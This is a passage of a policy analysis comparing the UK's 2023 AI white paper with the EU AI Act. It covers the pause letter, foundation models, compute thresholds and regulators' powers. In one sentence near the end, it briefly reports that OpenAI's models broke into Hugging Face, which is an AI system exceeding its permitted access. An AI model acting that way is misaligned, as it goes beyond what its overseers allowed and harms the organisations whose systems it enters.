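The government addressed the principles to regulators, and companies would encounter them mainly through regulators' guidance. A regulator would assess each principle, apply it to AI within its remit, and explain how it fits with existing law. Where two principles conflicted, the regulator would decide which mattered more. The principles created no new rights, and the government noted that its approach would not create new routes to redress "at this stage".

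After a trial period, and when Parliament had time, the government expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator under that duty would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but could then decide its sector needed no action. The government would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. It did not say what would count as failure, but planned to publish proposals on that, including any "thresholds or triggers" for stepping in, six to twelve months later.

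Government departments would carry out the central functions at first. They would monitor whether the scheme was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new developments, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, advise businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules. The government thought an independent body might take over some of this later.

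The white paper also adopted the idea of a regulatory sandbox. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, already ran one that had worked with more than 800 businesses and, by one estimate, got them to market 40 per cent faster on average. The government wanted to start with one sector and several regulators, and preferred giving businesses tailored advice to letting them test products under relaxed rules. Turner's *UK Gov Launches First AI White Paper Amid Open Letter Pushback* put the sandbox's budget at £2 million.

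The white paper's timetable was slow compared with the debate around it. In the first six months, the government planned to issue the principles with initial guidance, respond to a consultation and publish a roadmap. Over the next six months, it would encourage the main regulators to publish their own guidance. The first monitoring report, covering whether the UK needed legislation, would come after a year or more. A six-month pause starting in late March 2023 would have ended before most regulators were due to publish guidance.

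### A fictional insurer

The UK Government invented a company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, to show businesses what the scheme would do for them. The company is designing an algorithm to set insurance premiums. It wants to obey the law but can't tell exactly what that requires. Data protection law, equality law, consumer protection law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 could all apply. No one helps the company work out how they fit together, so it has delayed the product's launch.

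Under the new scheme, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would each define fairness in its own field. The government hoped they would then issue joint guidance on AI in insurance. Once the rules were explained, the company could use the regulators' risk assessment templates, follow technical standards for reducing bias, and launch.

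Elsewhere in the white paper, the government raised the hardest problem in this example, which is that regulators may find it difficult to judge whether an algorithm is fair without sensitive personal data about the people it affects. To check that it was not charging one ethnic group more than another, AI Fairness Insurance might need to know its customers' ethnicity, which data protection law discourages it from collecting freely. The equality regulator and the data protection regulator could easily give the company different advice. The central functions would help to find and settle such conflicts, but the white paper gives none of the officials involved the power to overrule a regulator.

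Enforcement would rest on existing law. If the company discriminated unlawfully, a regulator or a customer could act under the Equality Act, as before. If it fell short of a principle without breaking any law, a regulator could do little, because regulators who enforced a principle beyond their powers might face a legal challenge, as the government warned in a footnote. The company would get clearer advice, which would help its customers only if the company followed it.

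The government used the example of a firm that had already paused because the rules were confusing, and offered the scheme as a way to end the delay. The institute wanted developers to wait until they could show that their systems were safe. A pricing algorithm is not equivalent to a successor to GPT-4, but the two cases show how differently the government and the institute saw delay in the spring of 2023.

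### Why ministers did not want a law yet

The UK Government thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would burden small firms most, since they rarely have staff to spare for working through complicated rules. In 2019, 98.8 per cent of businesses in the digital sector had fewer than 50 employees. The Government also feared that a law would go out of date as the technology changed. It wanted more evidence before choosing legal measures, and cited Vallance's warning about rushing.

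Ministers also had an openly commercial motive. The UK could set its own rules after leaving the European Union, and Donelan wanted it to be "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology". Donelan (2023), in a *Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* to the Commons, contrasted the plan with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere", at a time when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Many who commented on the 2022 paper doubted that British firms would gain much from different rules, since a company that sells abroad tends to follow the strictest rules it meets.

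The risk of burdening start-ups is a reasonable argument against detailed rules for companies, but it is a poor explanation for the government's delay of the duty of due regard. That duty would have fallen on regulators, and each of them could have decided to ask nothing of business. The need for evidence explains the delay better, though the government was going to collect that evidence from the same regulators, some of whom had already told it that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all.

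Ministers also reassured critics that Parliament could reliably pass targeted measures if a problem emerged, yet they promised the duty only "when parliamentary time allows". If Parliament lacked time for a modest duty that ministers expected to want, it might also lack time for an urgent measure.

Businesses favoured starting without legislation, but they also told the government that the lack of common rules across sectors made them uncertain and could slow the use of AI.

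### Foundation models

The pause letter was about training models more powerful than GPT-4. The white paper comes closest to that subject in a short passage on foundation models, the government's term for models trained on vast amounts of data that people can adapt to many tasks. The government acknowledged that researchers did not agree on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. A few organisations build them and many more businesses build on them, so a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product that uses it.

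The government concluded that large language models, one kind of foundation model, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". This is a serious gap in a scheme that depends on regulators' remits. The Financial Conduct Authority can question an insurer about its chatbot, and the medicines regulator can question the maker of a diagnostic tool. But both regulators may lack authority over the company that trained the model used in both products, because that company has not itself put the model to any particular use.

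The government nevertheless thought it would be "premature" to take specific action on foundation models, because it might stifle innovation, prevent people from adopting AI and distort the market. It also opposed placing too much responsibility on developers, because others could use their models in so many ways. Some respondents to the 2022 paper had argued instead that making developers, often large companies, answer for their models would help innovation by relieving small firms of the liability. A small firm can't inspect or repair a model it rents, so these respondents had a good point, at least for faults that arise in training. The government's objection is stronger when a customer misuses a sound model, because the developer is less able to prevent that harm.

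The white paper did raise one measure that would have applied to training. The government could monitor the compute that developers use to train language models, because compute is "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. This could include a legal requirement to report models over a certain size. The white paper gives no threshold, and notes that the measure would become less useful if development moved towards open-source models, which anyone can download. The measure appears as an example in a case study, with a consultation question on whether respondents agreed that it was a potential tool.

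A reporting rule would not have slowed anyone down, but of everything in the white paper, it would have done the most to make a pause possible. The Future of Life Institute had asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and a government that wanted to enforce a limit on training would first need to know who was training what.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, discussed large training runs with a parliamentary committee on 4 July. A member of Parliament later asked what Donelan's department was doing to introduce reporting and licensing for them. Paul Scully, a minister in the department, agreed in his reply on 20 July that "the right guardrails must be in place". He then referred to the framework of principles, assurance techniques and technical standards, the same approach the government had set out in March.

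The government also planned to build more of this technology at home. It had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in another policy document, the Integrated Review Refresh. On the day of the white paper, Donelan told the Commons that the taskforce, drawn from government and industry, would strengthen British capability.

### Tolerating some risk

The government did mention the danger that most worried the institute, listing "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among high-impact, low-probability threats in a box about the central risk function. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Officials would monitor such risks, along with the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

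In the next paragraph of the box, the government explains that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases". The institute had wanted developers to show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt before training it. Under the government's approach, a developer could go ahead unless officials had identified a risk serious enough to justify intervening.

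For most uses of AI, the government's approach is the better one. If AI Fairness Insurance sets some premiums wrongly, regulators can find out, the company can refund its customers, and everyone can learn from the mistake. No government could demand proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt for every pricing tool and scheduling program. But regulators cannot learn by experience how to prevent a catastrophe that happens once, and even an improbable catastrophe is a concern because of its size. The government put both kinds of risk on one register and applied the same rule of proportionality to both. It planned to publish a draft of the register for consultation a year or more after the white paper.

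### The formal answers to the pause letter

On 30 March a member of Parliament asked Donelan's department whether it would respond to the letter, and the department answered on 17 April. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people had raised doubts about some of the letter's signatures, that some researchers whose work it cited had concerns, and that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". He called the government's plans for a central risk function "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. He also thought the government's work on standards and assurance (ways to test and certify AI) was in line with the institute's wish for shared safety protocols.

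The institute's own checks and the Reuters report had shown that the first two remarks were accurate. But a false signature shows only that the institute's checks were poor, and Scully did not say in his reply whether a pause was a good idea.

His third remark was true only in a narrow sense. The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter to AI labs and did not name the UK, but it also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs failed to act quickly. Turner quoted that sentence in an article on the letter and the white paper in the week both came out. By 17 April Google and OpenAI had replied without agreeing to stop, so the letter's condition for government action had arguably been met.

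The UK could not have granted the whole request, because Parliament could have restricted training in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, but not at OpenAI in California. This would have been a strong reason for declining to act alone, but Scully mentioned DeepMind only to praise it as an example of responsible innovation.

His claim that the white paper matched the letter's aims is easier to judge with the requests side by side.

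| What the institute asked for | The white paper's position |
|---|---|
| A halt to training beyond GPT-4, imposed by governments if labs do not agree | No discussion |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | No, because a new regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" |
| Tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power | Reporting of training compute is a possible tool, open to consultation |
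| Shared safety protocols with outside auditors | Government will promote assurance techniques and technical standards |
| Marking of synthetic content | A consultation question on whether organisations should disclose their use of AI |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Too soon to decide |

The white paper and the letter do overlap on monitoring and standards. The government had refused, deferred or not addressed the letter's other requests. Scully was comparing the white paper with the letter's general aim of safety, which most AI policies would match.

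On the same day, a member of the House of Lords had asked the Foreign Office a more ambitious question, about what plans the government had to work with partners at the United Nations Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The reply, also given on 17 April, repeated that the letter did not expressly target any government and agreed that working with international partners was fundamental to dealing with the risks. The text on Parallel Parliament contains no plan for the Council and no opinion on the six-month pause.

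The UK took AI to the Security Council three months later. Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported that James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting during Britain's July presidency and called for global governance of AI "because AI knows no borders". The Chinese speaker warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American speaker said governments should not use it to censor or repress people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened his remarks by thanking the UK for convening the Council's first debate on AI (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). The member who wanted cooperation at the Council got this debate, but it did not bring a proposal to pause AI development.

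In May, another question in the Lords concerned warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from Google and Microsoft employees that companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess its risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Camrose (2023) replied for Donelan's department, again starting with the white paper.

### Gaps in the law

The most detailed criticism came in July 2023 from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body concerned with data and AI. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK* accepted the principles but asked whether regulators could apply them across the whole economy, whether they had the means, and whether they would act soon enough. It found large gaps in coverage. No single regulator fully oversees recruitment and employment, and a patchwork of bodies covers education and policing. There is often no direct regulator for retail or for much of central government,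 including benefits and tax fraud detection.

The institute commissioned AWO, a law firm, to test the legal protection in three scenarios. In the first, an employer uses AI to assign shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data, such as a face or voice, as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions gives benefits advice through a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO assumed that the government would carry out the white paper and pass its data protection bill as drafted. AWO gave the following ratings.

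| Question | Shifts at work | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation consider legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
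| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant does best overall, largely because finance has a strong regulator and a free ombudsman. The government's fictional insurer works in the same sector. The scheme would have looked weaker if the government had followed only its other invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which shortlists job applicants. That company would also get joint guidance, but from regulators that AWO thought lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably.

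The ratings show that the protection a person gets from the same principles varies greatly by sector. They are lawyers' judgements on three invented cases, so they can't show how often such harm occurs.

The UK Government had conceded in the white paper that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit. It said regulators should work with government to identify what to do, which might include changing remits or passing legislation, and that not every new risk would need a regulatory response. This fairly answers the claim that ministers had overlooked the problem, but it leaves a job applicant or benefits claimant with no one to complain to in the meantime. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an AI ombudsman to handle such complaints.

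The institute also objected that the government was weakening one of the laws on which the scheme relied. UK data protection law generally forbids organisations from making decisions with serious effects on a person by automated means alone. The bill would remove that ban for many decisions and require safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the outcome. Donelan defended the change in the Commons as aligning the law with the wider approach to AI. She added that a decision would escape the rules on automated decisions only if a human did more than "rubber stamping". That addresses the fear that firms might add a token human to avoid the rules, but many fully automated decisions that are forbidden unless an exception applies would still become lawful.

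The institute thought regulators could satisfy the duty of due regard by simply telling the government that they had considered the principles. It wanted them to report to Parliament against set measures and publish data on their progress. The government regarded the freedom to decide that a principle needed no action as one of the duty's strengths. Which of them is right depends on how willing regulators would be to act without being made to, and a duty to report could easily have shown this.

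### Precaution

Carnegie UK (2023), the foundation that devised the approach behind the government's Online Safety Bill, told the consultation in June that the plan to "wait and see" was "fundamentally flawed". It expected harmful features of AI to become entrenched long before each regulator had gathered the evidence to act, and it wanted the government to adopt the precautionary principle.

Carnegie UK meant the version of the precautionary principle that a group of British officials published in 2002, after the scares over BSE (mad cow disease) and genetically modified food. It applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur to people, animals, plants or the environment, and the science is too uncertain for anyone to assess the risk with confidence. Even then, a business may usually carry on at its own risk while managing the danger, although people often take the principle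 to mean banning anything that might be dangerous. Carnegie UK preferred managing the risk to prohibition, and called the mood about AI a "moral panic". Its argument therefore supports putting duties on developers early, but not a pause.

The second condition was close to being met by the government's own account, since it had acknowledged that researchers disagreed about the risks of foundation models. The UK Government had concluded from the same uncertainty that specific action would be premature. In effect, it answered calls for precaution with a policy of proportion. It would wait until a risk was clear enough to justify the cost of dealing with it, and use the central functions to spot the risk in time. How well this works depends on how quickly officials can notice a harm and change the rules, and the white paper's timetable allowed at least a year before the first full report.

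Carnegie UK also pointed to an existing law, section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires anyone who supplies an article for use at work to make sure it is safe and to do whatever testing that takes. The government had confirmed in 2018 that this applied to AI software, but the white paper does not mention the Act. Reminding companies of it would have cost nothing and placed no new burden on them, so the omission is hard to defend on the government's own terms. However, the Act deals with health and safety, so it might help a warehouse worker injured by an automated machine but not a customer of AI Fairness Insurance whose premium was unfairly high.

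The foundation did agree with one of the government's main choices, to keep sector regulators in the lead. It thought a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion.

### The government's own use of AI

Sanchez-Graells disagreed, and wanted a dedicated authority for AI in the public sector. He described the white paper's vision as the belief that AI could be regulated "in a world-leading manner without doing anything much at all". He thought the government was unwilling to protect citizens from its own conduct, because the white paper neither banned any use of AI nor set minimum requirements for high-risk uses, such as decisions about access to public services or decisions in policing and the courts.

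AWO's chatbot case gives him some support. AWO rated prevention worse there than in either private-sector case, because the Information Commissioner's Office takes a light approach to public bodies and the guidance on government use of AI is not binding. A claimant could still appeal a benefits decision and go to an ombudsman afterwards. The UK Government relied on existing law here as well, expecting public authorities to respect the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the extra equality duty that applies to public bodies. Those laws bind the state, but a claimant given bad advice by a chatbot may never learn enough to use them.

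Sanchez-Graells also found an inconsistency in the argument against a new regulator. The government feared that such a body would clash with existing regulators, yet its own scheme depended on a dozen or more regulators cooperating well. He separately warned that if regulators leave difficult questions to technical standards, power passes to the private organisations that write them, and he called this a privatisation of AI regulation. The government saw standards as a practical supplement that firms could update quickly. Industry expertise is useful in writing standards, and the risk he described depends on whether regulators treat them as advice or as proof of compliance.

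He warned that the sandbox Vallance had recommended could lead to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Understaffed regulators would be working beside companies that knew far more about the technology. He gave less weight to a benefit of the sandbox, the chance for officials to learn how AI products work.

### Powers and money

The critics agreed most closely about regulators' resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that some regulators can't compel companies to hand over the code and data needed for a technical audit, and that education regulators in particular lack powers over data. It also feared that regulators might set aside principles that seemed to conflict with their statutory duties. Academics at the University of Bristol complained that the government had not mapped regulators' remits and powers before building a scheme on them,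 making it nearly impossible to judge whether the scheme would work. They also thought that a mandate to put innovation first could erode regulators' independence.

The government had examined a small group of regulators and found that some were well prepared and others wanted help. It admitted that many regulators lacked expertise in AI, and put this down mostly to competition with private firms for few candidates. It suggested a shared pool of experts, or more cooperation through the forum Donelan had written to in March, and it had commissioned research on what regulators could do. It did not expect to extend any regulator's remit.

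A shared pool would suit small regulators that need an AI specialist only occasionally. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed it but doubted it would be enough. It called for funding on the scale of other safety regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines, which receive tens of millions of pounds a year or more. Carnegie UK pointed to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which had about 1,000 staff and permission to recruit 300 more to police social media. It suggested that companies supplying AI should pay for the oversight, as large online platforms eventually would for Ofcom's.

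The white paper does not specify an amount of new funding for regulators to apply the principles. In its foreword, Donelan listed £900 million for a new research computing facility and a supercomputer able to run large AI models.

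## The EU's AI Act and how it compares with the UK approach

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, issued a draft AI law on 21 April 2021, almost two years before the UK published its white paper. Ministers from the member states, meeting in the Council, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a common text, which took them until 2024. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) binds companies in all 27 member states, unlike the UK's five principles, which were not legally binding. Like the UK, the EU did not order anyone to stop training models, but the Act includes rules for the kind of model that the pause letter was about. The negotiators nearly failed to agree on those rules.

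### General models enter the draft

The Commission based its 2021 draft on product safety law. The draft would ban a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, would count as high-risk and have to meet set requirements before sale. Companies would have to tell users when they were talking to a chatbot, and most other AI would face no new rules. Like the UK's context-based regulation, this approach works only if somebody knows what a system is for. It did not suit models sold for no particular purpose, which the EU calls general-purpose AI models and the UK white paper called foundation models.

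Governments in the Council tried to fill this gap in their common position of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the Commission to work out how. Parliament was still debating its own version when the pause letter appeared in March 2023.

On 17 April, the day Paul Scully gave the UK's formal reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter, twelve Members of the European Parliament answered it in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All twelve were working on the Act. They came from five political groups and included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led the negotiations for Parliament. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful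 AI needed "significant political attention".

That summary was generous, since the letter's main demand was a halt to training, which the members neither supported nor rejected. They promised to add rules for foundation models to the Act, and asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and then US president Joe Biden to convene a world summit. They also wanted AI companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of what they were building. The twelve members could not have imposed a pause themselves, but Parliament could have put one in its version of the Act and tried to persuade the Council to accept it.

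Scully had answered the institute by pointing to existing UK plans, whereas members of the European Parliament promised new, binding rules. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, thought that the pause letter had partly inspired them. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the six months since its letter, it listed the strengthened EU draft first among the developments. The letter probably added some urgency, but EU governments had already written the idea into their position of December 2022.

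### The executives' protest

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Under its version, developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce the models' risks before release, whatever people later used them for. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Companies objected within about two weeks. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, reported on 30 June that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the heads of Renault and Siemens had signed a protest to the EU. In their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the signatories predicted that heavy rules on foundation models would drive innovative companies abroad and investors away. They thought that countries with the most powerful language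 models would have a decisive advantage, and warned Europe not "to stay on the sidelines".

They accepted that the law must require standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before companies introduce new models. But because "we know very little about the real risks", they wanted the law to state only broad principles, which an expert EU body would then apply and keep adapting. This is close to the UK white paper, except that British ministers had refused to create a new body. The UK Government had also treated uncertainty as a reason for restraint.

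The signatories' warning that companies would leave was weaker than their complaint about cost. The Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they are based, so a firm that moved to California would escape the rules only by giving up its European customers. On cost, Parliament's version would have imposed the same duties on a start-up as on Google. The signatories included the three founders of Mistral AI, a French company then about two months old.

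### Three governments against Parliament

By the autumn, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in the final round of talks. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) cites the site's 10 November report that French opposition to any rules on foundation models was putting the whole law at risk. Germany and Italy supported France. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had also been pressing for lighter rules.

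The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters described in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if companies kept breaking the codes. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the proposal was "a declaration of war".

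France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". This is true of an insurer's pricing formula, which is harmless in a classroom exercise but may be unfair when used to sell insurance. The argument is less convincing for a general model. If a model will help any user break into computer systems, every product built on it carries that danger, and customers cannot remove it. The white paper had already acknowledged this problem with defects in foundation models.

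The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament kept binding rules and fines for general-purpose models, but only a few developers would face the heavier duties. The deal also kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators elsewhere had relied on ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations.

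### Two tiers and a number

All providers of general-purpose models must document how they built their models, give information to firms that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

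The EU uses training compute to identify these models. Under Article 51, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross that threshold. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach it in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A firm that reserves those chips for two months therefore knows before it starts training that its model will cross the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

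Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold is close to the one the Future of Life Institute had in mind, though the institute did not give a figure. The institute asked labs to stop training systems beyond GPT-4's level, whereas the Act lets companies exceed its threshold as often as they like if they accept the additional duties.

The EU acknowledged that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities. In a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators call it "one of the relevant approximations" and note that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. So a provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the list after considering factors such as its training data and the kinds of input it handles, and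 it can change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

### What the Act can stop

Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain uses of AI, including social scoring and systems that infer employees' emotions at work. National authorities will be able to order a company to withdraw a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against general-purpose models. According to HWSW's Hungarian report *Élesedtek az AI Act szankciói*, it can restrict a model or bar it from the EU, which the institute had not asked for in 2023.

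All these powers apply when somebody sells, supplies or uses AI. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and it sets no size or level of danger at which training must stop. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept to this approach even when it added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. Providers may not market a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. But the Omnibus states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images.

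The Act affects development in one indirect way, by requiring providers of the most advanced models to consider risks that arise during development as well as after release. The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model, or release it, only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest thing in the EU's system to a conditional pause, but each company decides what counts as acceptable before the Commission reviews its reasoning. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

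Under the Act's research exemption, a lab could use an unreleased prototype internally for months, and the Commission would have little to enforce. This is the sort of gap that worried people after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the Act with the UK scheme as the white paper described it in 2023.

| | UK white paper | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
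| Legal force | Principles without legal force; a duty on regulators to have due regard to them might follow | Binding law in every member state |
| Who enforces | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
| What triggers duties | A regulator decides that a use of AI in its field needs action | A listed use, or the sale of a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP |
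| Foundation models | No specific rules; reporting of training compute is a possible tool | Documentation and copyright duties for all; risk duties for the most advanced |
| Penalties | None for ignoring the principles; existing laws keep their own | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Speed of change | Ministers can revise the principles at any time; new powers need an Act of Parliament | The Commission can adjust the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses; most other changes need a new EU law |

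The UK white paper's fictional insurer, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, illustrates the difference between the UK and EU approaches. The white paper does not specify what the company insures, which would matter a great deal in the EU. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance.

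Suppose the company sells health insurance in Ireland. Before launch it must set up a process for managing risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and arrange for a person to oversee the system. The Act does not require an outside inspector for this kind of tool, so the company assesses its own compliance. It must also enter the system in an EU database and consider how the tool might affect customers' fundamental rights. After launch, a customer can ask for an explanation of the software's part in a decision. The financial supervisor enforces these rules, and the maximum fine for a breach is €60 million for an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion.

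In Britain, the same company would get joint guidance from its regulators if they agreed on it, but it would have no new legal duties. Its customers would rely on existing law.

The white paper left open how an insurer can check its prices for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. The Act also addresses this problem. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, exceptionally and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extended this permission to other systems, so a car insurer could use it too. In most other respects, a car insurer's pricing tool would face much the same law in the EU and the UK.

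Now suppose a company in California trains a large general model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in London and Paris. Because the model is so large, the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. It also needs a representative in the EU. If the company's own tests suggest that the model can help criminals break into hospital computers, but it releases the model with weak safeguards, the Commission can demand the test results, evaluate the model itself, and order the company to fix it or withdraw it from the EU. If the company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the fine can reach €600 million.

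Under the white paper, no British regulator would have clear authority over that company as the model's developer, so none could demand the safety tests on the ground that the model was dangerous. The compute reporting that the government had suggested would at least have let ministers know that the model existed.

Neither the EU nor the UK system could have stopped the training in California. Even after a ban in Europe, the Commission could not stop the company from selling the model in New York or running it for its own engineers. But the EU is a large market, and a company that wants access to it has a reason to comply before it releases a model. This would give the EU limited power to bring about a pause. It can make recklessness more expensive for a company that depends on European sales, but it can't guarantee that a rival outside the market will stop too.

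### A blunt tool?

British ministers presented the EU's approach as a mistake to avoid. On 13 December 2023, five days after the deal in Brussels, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that the EU was "basically categorising sectors based on risk, which is quite a blunt tool" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She preferred to judge each use in context. She said that some member states had "deep concerns" that the Act would stifle innovation, and pointed to industry's response. She added that she had seen only the outline of the law and that it might change.

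Her description was not quite accurate. The Act lists particular uses within sectors, such as pricing health insurance but not car insurance, and some systems that perform only a narrow task within a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules. The Act is blunt in how it treats the remaining systems within a listed use. Any tool that prices health insurance by profiling customers counts as high-risk, whether it is a simple formula or a large neural network, and a regulator can't waive the requirements because a particular product seems harmless.

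The EU has since moved a little towards her view. The Omnibus narrows the Act's definition of a safety component, which determines whether many AI systems in products and infrastructure are high-risk. The definition now excludes software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. The white paper's scratch detector for power stations would probably be excluded.

Donelan also complained that the EU was too slow. Officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's AI Office would take two to three years to become fully functional, whereas the UK already had an institute that could test new models. "This whole thing will have moved on dramatically by that point," she told the committee. The AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models two years and eight months later, and by then the technology had moved on by several generations of models,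 as she had predicted. But the British institute could test a model only with the company's consent, which the AI Office would not need.

The EU's case for binding rules rests on the fact that companies cannot opt out of them. When Meta refused to sign the code of practice, it gave up a convenient way to show that it complies, but it still has to meet the legal duties. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that declines to take part has no duties. Binding rules also make every provider in the market bear the cost of complying, which addresses the worry Yoshua Bengio raised in 2023 that careful firms lose out to careless ones.

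The EU also adopted the Act partly to keep its internal market working, since companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in each country. Italy had already acted alone against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still argued in August 2026 that the Act gives innovators legal certainty. That is an advantage for companies that sell in many member states, but it may not outweigh the paperwork for a small firm with one product in one country. In the Omnibus, the EU conceded that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected".

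### A pause for the rules

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and the companies complained that they still did not know how to comply. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

Four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the proposal came out on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package of digital reforms. Legislators then separated the AI part and hurried it through so that it would take effect before the August deadline. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It was the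 first formal change to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The new dates depend on the type of system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models have not changed.

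The European Union gave two main reasons for delay in the Omnibus. The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. The first is a fair reason to wait, since a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. The white paper had warned that detailed rules would go out of date, but here the details were late. The second reason is harder to justify, because member states were responsible for the delay and the public bears the consequences. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point for supervision, which was due by August 2025.

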